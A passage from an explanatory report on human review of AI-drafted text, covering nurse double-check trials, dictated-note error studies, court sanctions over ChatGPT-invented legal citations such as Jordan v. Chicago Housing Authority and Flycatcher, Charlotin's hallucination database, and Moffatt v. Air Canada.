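In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted errors in the drugs. A third of the pairs who double-checked noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% of those who single-checked. NursingCenter (2019) reports that this difference was not statistically significant, and that double-checking more clearly helped nurses spot the wrong vial. Like the online workers who checked emissions figures, the pairs were better at catching visible errors than ones they had to work out.

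A larger simulation, published in March 2026, compared single checks with fully independent double checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals did both, in random order, on drugs with planted errors. They found 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with double checks. Two such nurses would have found about 89% if each had stayed as careful as when checking alone and their misses had been independent, so the second check delivered roughly half its potential benefit.

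Almost all of that benefit came from experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5% with double checks. For nurses with less than five years' experience, the rate fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These nurses did at least as well as their seniors when checking alone, and they found 26% more errors that way than as the first of two checkers. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article by researchers who ran a similar comparison, attributes the difference to social loafing. Early-career nurses may also have assumed that a colleague would know better.

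*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how each checker may leave responsibility to the other, and how a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one. The five-ninths figure assumes that either reviewer can stop the letter. If the junior clerk gives way whenever the two disagree, the supplier sends out every error that only she noticed.

Many reasons for skipping or rushing the second check are more ordinary. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and listed interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague, which training cannot fix. Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, spent 230 hours observing three English children's units and found that formal checks did not fit the way staff worked.

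Staff can also carry out a second check and still miss the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 drug errors that staff could have caught at the double check all reached the patient. In 14 of them, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. The count may leave out errors that the nurses did catch, so it doesn't give a catch rate. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants completed a median of one out of seven items in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the item checked most often.

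Some evidence points the other way. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (Machado, Henrique and colleagues, 2024) examined 452 prescriptions at a hospital in Rio de Janeiro. Patients missed doses on 11 of the 260 prescriptions with a double check and 27 of the 192 without one. The rate was about 70% lower with a double check, although the paper describes this as a 30% reduction. However, the study relied on nurses' records to count both missed doses and double checks. A dose that nobody marked as given counted as missed, and a double check counted only if a nurse had recorded and stamped it. A nurse who did the check and gave the dose but recorded neither would therefore appear to have missed both.

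Hospital + Healthcare also reports that after a hospital stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs, errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase among 4,417 children over 40 months. A small rise in rare errors could have gone unnoticed, but anyone who wants to keep a costly second check should have to explain why it would work better in their setting.

### Dictated notes and two kinds of reviewer

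Doctors' dictated notes are closer to AI drafts, because software writes the text and two people then correct it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes from two US health organisations. Speech recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor who had dictated the note reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

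| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors from 468 to 41. The doctors then removed about half of those that remained, leaving 21, though they removed only about 29% of all the errors that the transcriptionists left. These are net figures, because reviewers can also introduce errors.

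Much of the second reviewer's contribution probably came from knowing things the first did not. The transcriptionist could replay the recording, and the doctor knew the patient. In one draft, the software had changed "The patient disagreed with this recommendation" to say that the patient agreed. The altered sentence looks normal, but a transcriptionist can hear the mistake, and a doctor may remember the conversation.

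Some doctors clearly didn't read what they signed. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in, and 16 of the signed notes still contained these marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note described a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass", an error that neither review caught.

The study's two annotators only had to look for errors, yet on a sample of the notes each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the discrepancies involved minor words. The final error rates are therefore probably a little too low.

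A first reviewer in a law office or customer-service team is unlikely to reduce errors by 94%, because the transcriptionist could check every word against the recording, whereas someone checking an AI draft has to find the right source first. Zhou and colleagues also did not include notes reviewed only by a doctor, so the study does not show how much a doctor would have caught without the transcriptionist.

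*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write notes from medical consultations, cites the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review works. But that fall took two reviews, one of them by a trained specialist whom most users of these tools do not have. The paper also mentions a service in which a human scribe reviewed the AI's notes, but it reports a 12.1% rise in a measure of doctors' productivity and no count of errors. None of the studies of double checks or dictation had two people review text written by a large language model, so the benefit of a second reviewer for AI drafts is still a guess.

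### Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority

In an Illinois case, several reviewers all left the same check to someone else. In January 2025, a jury awarded $24 million to the families of two children who had suffered brain damage from lead paint in a Chicago Housing Authority apartment. The judge had barred the authority from suggesting that the lead came from elsewhere unless an expert supported the theory. On 17 March, the authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, filed a motion challenging the verdict. The firm argued that the judge's restriction was wrong and cited Mack v. Anderson, in which the Supreme Court had supposedly allowed such evidence.

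Mack v. Anderson does not exist. The citation alone should have looked odd to an Illinois lawyer, because it pointed to the reports of the state's appellate court, not its supreme court.

According to the Circuit Court of Cook County's order of 5 December 2025, the case got into the motion after Danielle Malaty, a partner at the firm, used ChatGPT for research and drafting and did not check the cases it produced. She told the court she knew ChatGPT could hallucinate but did not know it could invent a case complete with a reference. She also knew that three other partners would review her work before it was filed.

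Daniel Woods received her drafts. William O'Connell, who co-led the firm's appellate group, ran the team preparing the motion. Larry Mason, the lead trial lawyer and the signatory, gave the finished draft what he called "a final look-through" for typos and factual accuracy. He said he had not expected to "cite check over 58 cases". He also avoided the argument about other sources of lead because he "kept losing that one" at trial. The client also commented on a draft. Mason's assistant then filed the motion using a template that already contained his electronic signature.

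Mason trusted the draft because O'Connell was the appellate expert and because Mason believed the firm banned AI. According to the firm's letter to the court, the ban had ended five days before the filing, and the new policy allowed lawyers to use AI if they meticulously reviewed its output. Malaty was relying on the reviewers, and she had already broken the ban that Mason was relying on.

The families' lawyer could not find Mack v. Anderson and told the court on 20 May. In June, the firm apologised in a footnote for "an improper case citation", blamed one lawyer's use of AI and fired Malaty. At a hearing on 17 July, Mason said three times that the problem was limited to one case.

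He was wrong. The families' lawyer then identified 14 places where the motion misrepresented real cases. For example, the motion claimed that the court in Barry v. Owens-Corning had upheld a reduction in an excessive award, but the court had refused to reduce a $12 million verdict. The lawyer also found false quotations and citations in two earlier filings, one of which cited a second invented case. Mason had had 58 days since the first complaint to read roughly 58 cases, or about one a day.

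The claim that one citation in 58 was false also makes the problem sound harder to catch than it was. About 14 were wrong, so even a spot check of ten cases would very probably have exposed the problem before filing.

Judge Thomas Cushing ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500. The total covered the 59.5 hours the families' lawyer spent on the matter, at $1,000 an hour. The judge also struck out two sections of the motion. The housing authority therefore lost its arguments about other sources of lead and about excessive damages, and those arguments may well have been worth far more than the fine.

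Cushing did not sanction Malaty, Woods or O'Connell, because the Illinois rule applies to the person who signs. Malaty had already lost her job. The day before the July hearing, another judge had fined her $10 for about a dozen invalid citations in a different case. She did not mention the fine when Cushing asked about her honesty.

Mason argued that nobody could expect him to check every case, but Cushing held that a reasonable inquiry would at least include reading a newly found, favourable case on the central dispute of the trial. Cushing also advised that the lawyer who did the work, or actively supervised it, should be the one to sign.

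The firm blamed AI for only the two invented cases and did not explain the other errors. The case is therefore better evidence of failed review than of ChatGPT's failings. It also doesn't show how many errors the partners removed before filing. But Goldberg Segalla, with about 440 lawyers, and Sullivan & Cromwell, where a second review also failed, both had plenty of people who could have read the cited cases.

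### Designing a second check

Mason checked the facts and the typos, but nobody made sure that anyone had read the cases. The supplier can avoid this by giving each reviewer a different task and putting a name next to each check:

| Check | Owner | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Units, price and refund | Billing clerk | Bill, meter reading, tariff |
| Rule cited, and what it leaves out | Regulation specialist | Current Refund Code, bill |
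| Promised payment date | Regulation specialist | Refund policy |
| Final version | Regulation specialist, who signs | Both sets of corrections |

When reviewers divide the work, each claim gets one check instead of two, so the specialist has to be good enough to make up for the missing check. Suppose a clerk catches 80% of wrong amounts and 30% of misapplied rules, close to the rates for online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Two such clerks who independently checked the whole letter would catch 96% of the wrong amounts and 51% of the misapplied rules. If one clerk checks only amounts and a specialist checks only rules, the clerk catches 80% of the wrong amounts, and the share of misapplied rules caught depends on the specialist. If the two kinds of error are equally common and equally harmful, dividing the work is better when the specialist catches more than 67% of misapplied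 rules. It should also take less time, because nobody does the same work twice.

Two reviewers can both miss an error when each has only some of the facts needed to spot it. The draft refund letter left out a one-year deadline, and the bill was eleven months old. The clerk knew the date of the bill and the specialist knew the deadline, but neither fact alone showed that the deadline was close. The specialist in the table therefore also needs the bill.

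Each owner should check the draft against sources instead of reading it for sense. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. By that definition, Mason's search for typos did not check the cases. The approval form should record what the reviewer compared, such as "refund recalculated from meter reading and tariff", because a box marked "approved" doesn't show what they compared. Specific instructions can also help people find errors. In a simulation of nurses' checks, adding an explicit step to verify the patient's identity raised the detection of identity errors by 65 percentage points.

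For the most dangerous claims, the supplier may still want two people to do the same check. The second reviewer should then not see the first reviewer's corrections or approval. Sydney's nurses shared such details despite a written rule against it, so software should hide the first result until the second reviewer has submitted hers. Both can start from the original draft and compare their corrections afterwards. They must then approve the combined version, because merging corrections can introduce new mistakes.

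Checking separately also lets the supplier estimate roughly how many errors both reviewers missed. If one reviewer finds 12 errors in a batch, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, but a small overlap is still a clear warning that many errors are getting through. The overlap can't give this warning if the second reviewer has seen the first's findings, because the two sets of findings are no longer independent.

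Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving mandatory double checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them properly. For the supplier, the higher-risk cases are a notice to a customer on a ventilator and a standard paragraph that goes into thousands of letters. The clerk should also be able to ask for a second opinion on any letter that worries her.

For ordinary refund letters, giving the first reviewer more time may be better value than adding a second reviewer. The £3 spent on each review pays for six minutes, while a full check could take 20. Two reviewers with six minutes each might both check the amount and run out of time before checking the rule, whereas one reviewer with twelve minutes could check the amount and the rule.

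## Court filings: the duty to verify, the record of failures and the penalties

Four partners worked on the Chicago Housing Authority's motion, but the judge penalised only the one who had signed it, along with the firm. Courts have long held whoever signs a filing responsible for what it says, however many people wrote or reviewed it. Generative AI has led courts to state this duty explicitly, though the duty itself has not changed.

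### What a signature certifies

Rule 11 requires lawyers in US federal courts to make a reasonable inquiry into the law as well as the facts. A lawyer who presents a brief certifies that, to the best of her knowledge, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a reasonable argument for changing it. The rule doesn't specify how many of the cited cases she must read, but the federal appeals court that covers New York answered that question in *Park v. Kim* in 2024. As Judge Katherine Polk Failla explains in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, which also confirms that they exist.

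The duty to verify is broad, but penalties are harder to impose. In New York's federal courts, a judge who raises the problem on her own initiative must find that the lawyer acted in bad faith before imposing a penalty. Bad faith includes suspecting that a citation is false and avoiding looking it up, but not making an honest mistake.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, interprets lawyers' ethical duties but doesn't bind courts. Under the opinion, lawyers should review AI output, including citations, before submitting it to a court. The standard for legal work in general is more flexible, and the right level of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI [generative AI] tool and the specific task" (quoted in Vaquill, 2026, a company that sells legal data). The opinion also calls for law firm managers to set clear policies on AI.

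Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing in Florida's state courts represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) applied this to people without lawyers as well in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. After giving the signer a chance to respond, a judge can reprimand them, strike out the document, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case.

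Florida's new rule is stricter than Rule 11 in one respect. Signers vouch for the grounds of a document only to the best of their knowledge, but that qualification doesn't apply to the authorities they cite. Under a literal reading, a lawyer who looked up every case but miscopied one page number has made a false representation, though the judge need not punish her. It is less clear whether a brief that misdescribes a real case fails the requirement that authorities be "accurately cited." Judges may well decide that it does, since a Florida appeals court, in an opinion on FindLaw, told filers to check both that a case exists and that it supports the point.

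In June 2025, the High Court in England dealt with two sets of false citations together in Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey. In one case, a barrister had cited five judgments that did not exist. In the other, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of 45 citations were to non-existent cases, and the solicitor had relied on his own client's research. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty. It referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It also said more guidance would not be enough, and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps to make sure people followed it.

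### Signature, disclosure or certificate

Courts can rely on the ordinary signature, require filers to disclose their use of AI, or require a separate certificate that someone checked the citations.

The signature covers every error, whether it comes from ChatGPT, a tired associate or an old textbook, and it needs no new paperwork or definition of AI. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a special certificate for AI and decided against it. The signature's weakness is that people sign without thinking or, as in the Chicago case, let a template supply the signature. People who represent themselves may not know that signing certifies anything.

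Disclosure helps judges see which filings deserve a closer look. It also forces whoever signs the filing to ask colleagues whether they used AI, which might have exposed the problem in Chicago. But a lawyer can truthfully disclose that she used AI without having checked any citations, and the notice will become less informative as ordinary research tools add AI features. In January 2026, a Philadelphia judge fined a lawyer over eight fake citations that came from what Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) calls one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". If nearly every brief carries the same notice, judges will learn nothing from it. Until then, even careful lawyers have a reason to hide their use of AI, because disclosing it may make a judge trust their briefs less.

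A certificate is more useful because it states what the signatory must have done. A lawyer who has signed one can hardly claim that she didn't know she had to look up the cases, and signing takes almost no extra work for someone who has already checked. Critics can fairly reply that it repeats an existing duty, and that a busy lawyer can paste it into a template without checking anything. Local courts also create their own versions. Several of Florida's judicial circuits had issued their own disclosure and certificate orders, which the state's supreme court called reasonable but a "patchwork".

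Florida made a filer's signature certify what a separate certificate would, and barred its courts from requiring anything further about AI use or accuracy. This is simpler for honest filers, but it loses the one real advantage of a separate certificate, that filers have to notice it.

Some judges ask for evidence of the check instead of a promise, though so far mainly from people who have already filed something false. A judge in Montana ordered one litigant to file paper copies of every authority he cited, according to an early 2026 copy of *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. Copies are harder to fake than a certificate. They would not themselves reveal that a brief misdescribes a real case, but they would give the judge the text. Requiring copies from everyone would burden litigants who can't afford a legal database, so requiring a link to a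 free copy, where one exists, may be a better general rule.

### From Mata v. Avianca to default judgment

In Mata v. Avianca, the first of these cases to become famous, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research while trying to prevent the dismissal of a passenger's injury claim against an airline. They did so partly because their firm's subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

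In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them and to write to their client and each judge named on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin, the penalty was for more than the original mistake. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they stood by the fake cases after they had good reason to doubt them.

In Flycatcher, a lawyer knew about Mata and still did not check his brief. Flycatcher, a toy company, sued a group of sellers in New York over its trademarks and the alleged sale of stolen goods. Steven Feldman, who represented one of the sellers, Affable Avenue, filed the brief in June 2025, asking the court to dismiss the claims. Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, found that it cited at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

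MacMull was on Feldman's side of the lawsuit and had little to gain from embarrassing him. He emailed Feldman a list of the errors and urged him to withdraw the brief. Feldman asked MacMull to check the corrected version and claimed that he had already told the court about the problem. MacMull told the court himself because Feldman had not done so.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. Feldman answered a day late and compared lawyers to the scribes of "the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal". He also attributed a quotation to the Mata ruling that came from an article about it. The article was on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm in the Chicago case. In August, two weeks before a hearing on his conduct, Feldman submitted another brief that cited a non-existent case, Himmelstein v. Comcast. He had cited the real Himmelstein case correctly in an earlier letter.

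At the hearing, Feldman testified that he had found cases through Google and then put his first brief through three rounds of AI review, using the research tool vLex, then a citation checker called Paxton AI, then AI again. He suggested that one of these checks had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He knew that a bar association library offered free access to the main legal databases, but he said he "didn't have the time" to go. Failla said that a quarter of his cases were invented, and Feldman corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

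Failla did not believe most of this. She concluded that AI had invented the cases and that nobody had looked them up. She added that his account would not have excused him even if it were true, because no amount of automated review replaces reading the cases.

On 5 February 2026, the judge struck out Affable's papers and entered default judgment against it. Affable lost without a ruling on whether it had done what Flycatcher alleged, and the court will decide later how much it owes. The judge gave weight to Feldman's bad faith, the time everyone else had spent on his filings and, above all, that he continued his conduct after her warnings.

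The penalty fell mostly on the client, Affable, which had not written any of the briefs. Rule 11 does not let a judge fine a client for a lawyer's bad legal arguments, yet Affable lost its whole defence because of them. Judge Failla relied on the court's inherent powers as well as on Rule 11, and on the old principle that clients are bound by their lawyers' actions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice. Affable would have to pay another lawyer, probably show that it would have done better with a competent defence, and collect from a sole practitioner with limited means.

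Removing Feldman from the case would have stopped the false citations with much less harm to Affable. Failla did warn in August that she was considering a default, which in principle gave Affable time to find another lawyer. But the warning went to Feldman, and Affable may never have heard about it.

On 9 October 2026, Failla ordered Feldman to pay MacMull $38,877.59, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut MacMull's fees by 10%, largely because of Feldman's limited ability to pay. At MacMull's rate of $575 an hour, the figures imply about 73 hours of work on the false citations and the fee claim, many times longer than Feldman would have needed to look up all 60 cases.

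The award also gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations. In at least two cases, other judges refused to award fees or grant relief to lawyers who had failed to point out AI errors, according to the ABA Journal.

### Whiting v. City of Athens

Van Irion and Russ Egli, the lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, refused to explain themselves. They had brought three appeals to the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, in lawsuits over a 2022 fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. In the court's ruling of 13 March 2026, Judge Bush (2026) lists more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact, excluding any that could be typing errors.

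The brief attributed one of the cases, Berg v. Knox County, to the Sixth Circuit itself. The judges could not find it in their own archive, and the only document on Westlaw that cited it was the brief. The brief also cited a real Supreme Court case, Fox v. Vice, but three passages it quoted from that case do not appear there.

The court had ordered Irion and Egli to say who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI and how they had checked the citations. It also asked for a copy of every cited case from Westlaw or LexisNexis, with the quoted words highlighted. A lawyer who had read the cases could have put this together fairly quickly. Irion and Egli replied that the order was void because a clerk rather than a judge had signed it.

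Nobody knows how the false citations got into the two lawyers' briefs. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the Sixth Circuit never expressly found that AI had produced them. AI is the most likely explanation, but the lawyers would have broken the same duty if they had made up the cases themselves.

The court fined each lawyer $15,000, ordered them together to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs, and referred them for possible discipline. Tennessee's highest court had publicly censured Egli in 2017 for a lack of candour, and a federal trial court had suspended Irion for five years while the appeals were under way. The court did not punish their client, Glenn Whiting, because it had no evidence that he had taken part, a standard under which Affable would have kept its defence.

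The penalty totals about $56,300, although several accounts put it above $100,000, apparently by mistake. The ruling fines each of the two lawyers $15,000 for all three appeals together, and a statement from the City of Athens (2026) gives the same figure. *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, by the law firm Dinsmore, reports legal fees of $26,315.09 and no costs to double. It reaches a total of $116,315.09 by counting a fine of $45,000 for each lawyer, perhaps because there were three appeals.

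### What lawyers do after someone notices

Many judges punish a lawyer's response to a false citation more than the citation itself. Vaquill quotes two examples from federal appeals courts in 2026. In Fletcher v. Experian, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In Lnu v. Blanche, the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said it might have imposed less if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they corrected their brief.

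A lawyer who removes fake cases from a filing must also correct the legal claims they supported. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the claims in, and a federal court in Oregon called this a cover-up. By Vaquill's count, the $110,204.38 penalty is the largest for a US lawyer in Charlotin's database.

The Delaware Court of Chancery (2026) describes a similar problem in a ruling of 1 July. After the defendants found AI errors in the plaintiffs' brief, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version, which the defendants said treated the errors as typos. He then complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) notes that this response added to the judge's concern.

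Two North Carolina lawyers offered to write an article about AI errors for the state bar's journal, hoping to avoid sanctions. The judge wrote that the published article was "less than fully forthcoming" about their own mistakes, which appeared in five documents (*Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI Hallucination Errors*).

Leniency towards lawyers who admit a false citation is sensible, because the court and the other side need to know about the error quickly. But if lawyers can expect only a small fine when they apologise, they have less reason to check before filing, so courts probably need to impose some penalty even on those who admit the error immediately.

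### Who answers when several lawyers handle a brief

An out-of-state lawyer often has to work with local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise in that court. Local counsel may receive a brief that someone else wrote and file it an hour later.

In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over AI-invented authorities in a brief from the previous year. Keckley (2026) reports in Law360 that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

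Other judges have been harsher. In a case involving Mississippi lawyers, the court removed local counsel, fined them $1,000 each and referred them to the bar authorities. One of them had neither drafted the filings nor used AI, and the judge accepted that he had not acted in bad faith. The judge still called the case a "prime example" of the risk of acting as a rubber stamp, according to the ruling as quoted in *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides*.

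In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), a company had spent weeks looking for local counsel. The lawyer it found signed a false brief alongside the main lawyer and filed it with his own login. In what appears to be the same case, Mealey's reports that the judge imposed a $4,000 fine on only one lawyer but ordered both to send the ruling to various interested parties.

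A good argument for sparing the Delaware lawyer is that fining people who accept blame discourages them from doing so. But if receiving a brief late is an excuse, local counsel have little reason to insist on seeing drafts earlier. Failla told Feldman, who also pleaded lack of time, that a lawyer who can't verify a citation should leave it out. Local counsel could apply the same rule to a whole brief and refuse to file it until they have read the cases, even if they have to ask the court for an extension.

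Firms can be liable too. The Delaware Court of Chancery cited a rule that makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, and ordered both a lawyer and his firm to explain under oath how they had used AI and what written policies the firm had at the time. In an Alabama bankruptcy case, a firm accepted responsibility for its lawyer's filings and paid all the fees the other side had requested, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). Holding firms responsible seems right, because a firm can give its lawyers time and database access that no individual signatory controls.

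### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's database is the best-known record of these cases. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI and found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill downloaded the file and counted the entries:

| Decisions | Number |
|---|---|
| All countries | 2,184 |
| United States | 1,492 |
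| US, people representing themselves | 885 |
| US, lawyers | 587 |
| US lawyers, 2023 | 4 |
| US lawyers, 2024 | 14 |
| US lawyers, 2025 | 207 |
| US lawyers, 2026 to early October | 361 |

One entry for a US lawyer has no date, so the years add up to 586. The other 692 decisions come from dozens of countries. Charlotin's January 2026 entries include cases from Australia, Chile, India, Israel and the UK, and a few involve judges or prosecutors. The large American share may partly reflect how many US rulings are online and how many people send them to him, so it is not good evidence that American lawyers are more careless.

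Many entries in the database record only a warning or an order to explain, though people often describe it as a list of sanctions. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US lawyer entries and a sum of money in 158. The median sum was $3,000, and some were legal fees, not fines. Only 117 entries name the AI tool, most often ChatGPT, though roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers.

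Charlotin says that the database does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations and AI use in court. A false citation gets in only if someone notices it, a judge discusses it in a decision and Charlotin learns of that decision. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody knows.

### Have penalties reduced false citations?

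After Mata, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that hope naive. The Sixth Circuit drew a similar conclusion in Whiting, where it justified its $15,000 fines by saying that smaller ones "have plainly been inadequate", given the continuous stream of new cases.

The growth in the database's total seems to support them:

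| Date | Decisions listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The first two totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Additions then rose to about five a day but did not rise further over the summer of 2026. This could mean that deterrence has started to work, but it could equally mean that Charlotin and his helpers cannot process decisions any faster, or that courts no longer write about every fake case they find.

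Better detection could also explain much of the earlier growth. eDiscovery Today doubts this, and asks why people haven't found more cases from 2023 and 2024 if they have become better at looking. But the database lists court decisions, so a fake citation that nobody noticed in 2023 left no decision to find today. Opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and Failla's award shows that they can be paid for finding it. Both could push the count up even while lawyers become more careful.

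Fines alone are probably a weak reason to check. Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to look up each of 60 cases, and her time is worth $300 an hour. Checking costs her $1,500. If the fine is $3,000, that cost is worthwhile only if she has at least a 50% chance of being fined for not checking. If the fine is $15,000, the chance must be at least 10%. Cao suggests that lawyers check because courts punish those who don't. This is more convincing when the consequуence is something other than a fine, such as suspension, a lost case or a client who sues.

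By the same calculation, courts could raise the chance of getting caught instead of the fine. A clerk who ran each brief through an automated citation checker and looked up whatever it flagged would find most wholly invented cases. That would deter careless lawyers more reliably than an occasional large penalty, and the judge would know about the fake cases before ruling.

Penalties don't stop everyone. Feldman filed new false citations after warnings, Irion and Egli did so while appealing earlier sanctions, and the fine in LiveVideo did not end the problem there. But repeat offenders get noticed, while the database doesn't show when a lawyer who paid $3,000 has read every case since. A fairer test would check a sample of later briefs by all the lawyers sanctioned in 2025 and compare them with briefs by similar lawyers who were never sanctioned.

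To find out whether rules and penalties deter lawyers in general, researchers would need to draw briefs at random from court records, check every citation and repeat this over time. They should include briefs from before ChatGPT, because lawyers made citation errors then too. If 1% of briefs contained an invented case and a new rule halved that share, researchers would need about 4,700 briefs from before the rule and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Automated checkers make this feasible, provided that people verify the citations flagged.

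Florida is an unusually good place to test whether certificates reduce false citations. Before June 2026, some of its circuits required disclosures and certificates and others did not, but all applied the same state law. Researchers could compare how the share of briefs with false citations changed in the two groups after the local orders took effect. If it fell by two percentage points in circuits with certificates and by half a point elsewhere, the certificates would plausibly account for the difference of one and a half points. Researchers could then check what happened when the statewide rule replaced the local orders. If false citations rose again in the circuits that lost their certificates, that would be strong evidence that a separate certificate prevents some false citations that a signature alone does not.

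## Replies to customers and patients

Most messages that companies and hospitals send have no signatory, unlike court filings. When they use AI for these messages, either a model drafts a reply and a member of staff approves, edits or discards it, or a chatbot answers the customer directly and no employee sees the answer unless someone complains.

How soon a reply is needed largely determines what kind of human review is possible. A customer using a chat window expects an answer within seconds, which is too little time for a reviewer to open the customer's account, let alone check a rule. A patient who writes to a doctor can usually wait a few hours, so staff have time to check the reply before sending it.

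### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, passengers who had already travelled could claim the discount "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The answer also linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept claims after the trip.

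Moffatt paid full price and applied for the discount six days later. Months of emails followed. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay the difference.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result.

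Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust that page more than the chatbot, or to check one against the other. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

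Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

An employee may well have written the chatbot's faulty answer, although people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. The conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT came out, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. The ruling would be the same whether a person or an AI wrote the answer, since Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

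The ruling is also narrower than some accounts suggest. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, whereas PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the ruling as making companies liable for whatever their AI systems tell customers, intentionally or not. A company with records of how it tested and monitored its chatbot could argue that it took reasonable care, though nobody knows how much care would be enough.

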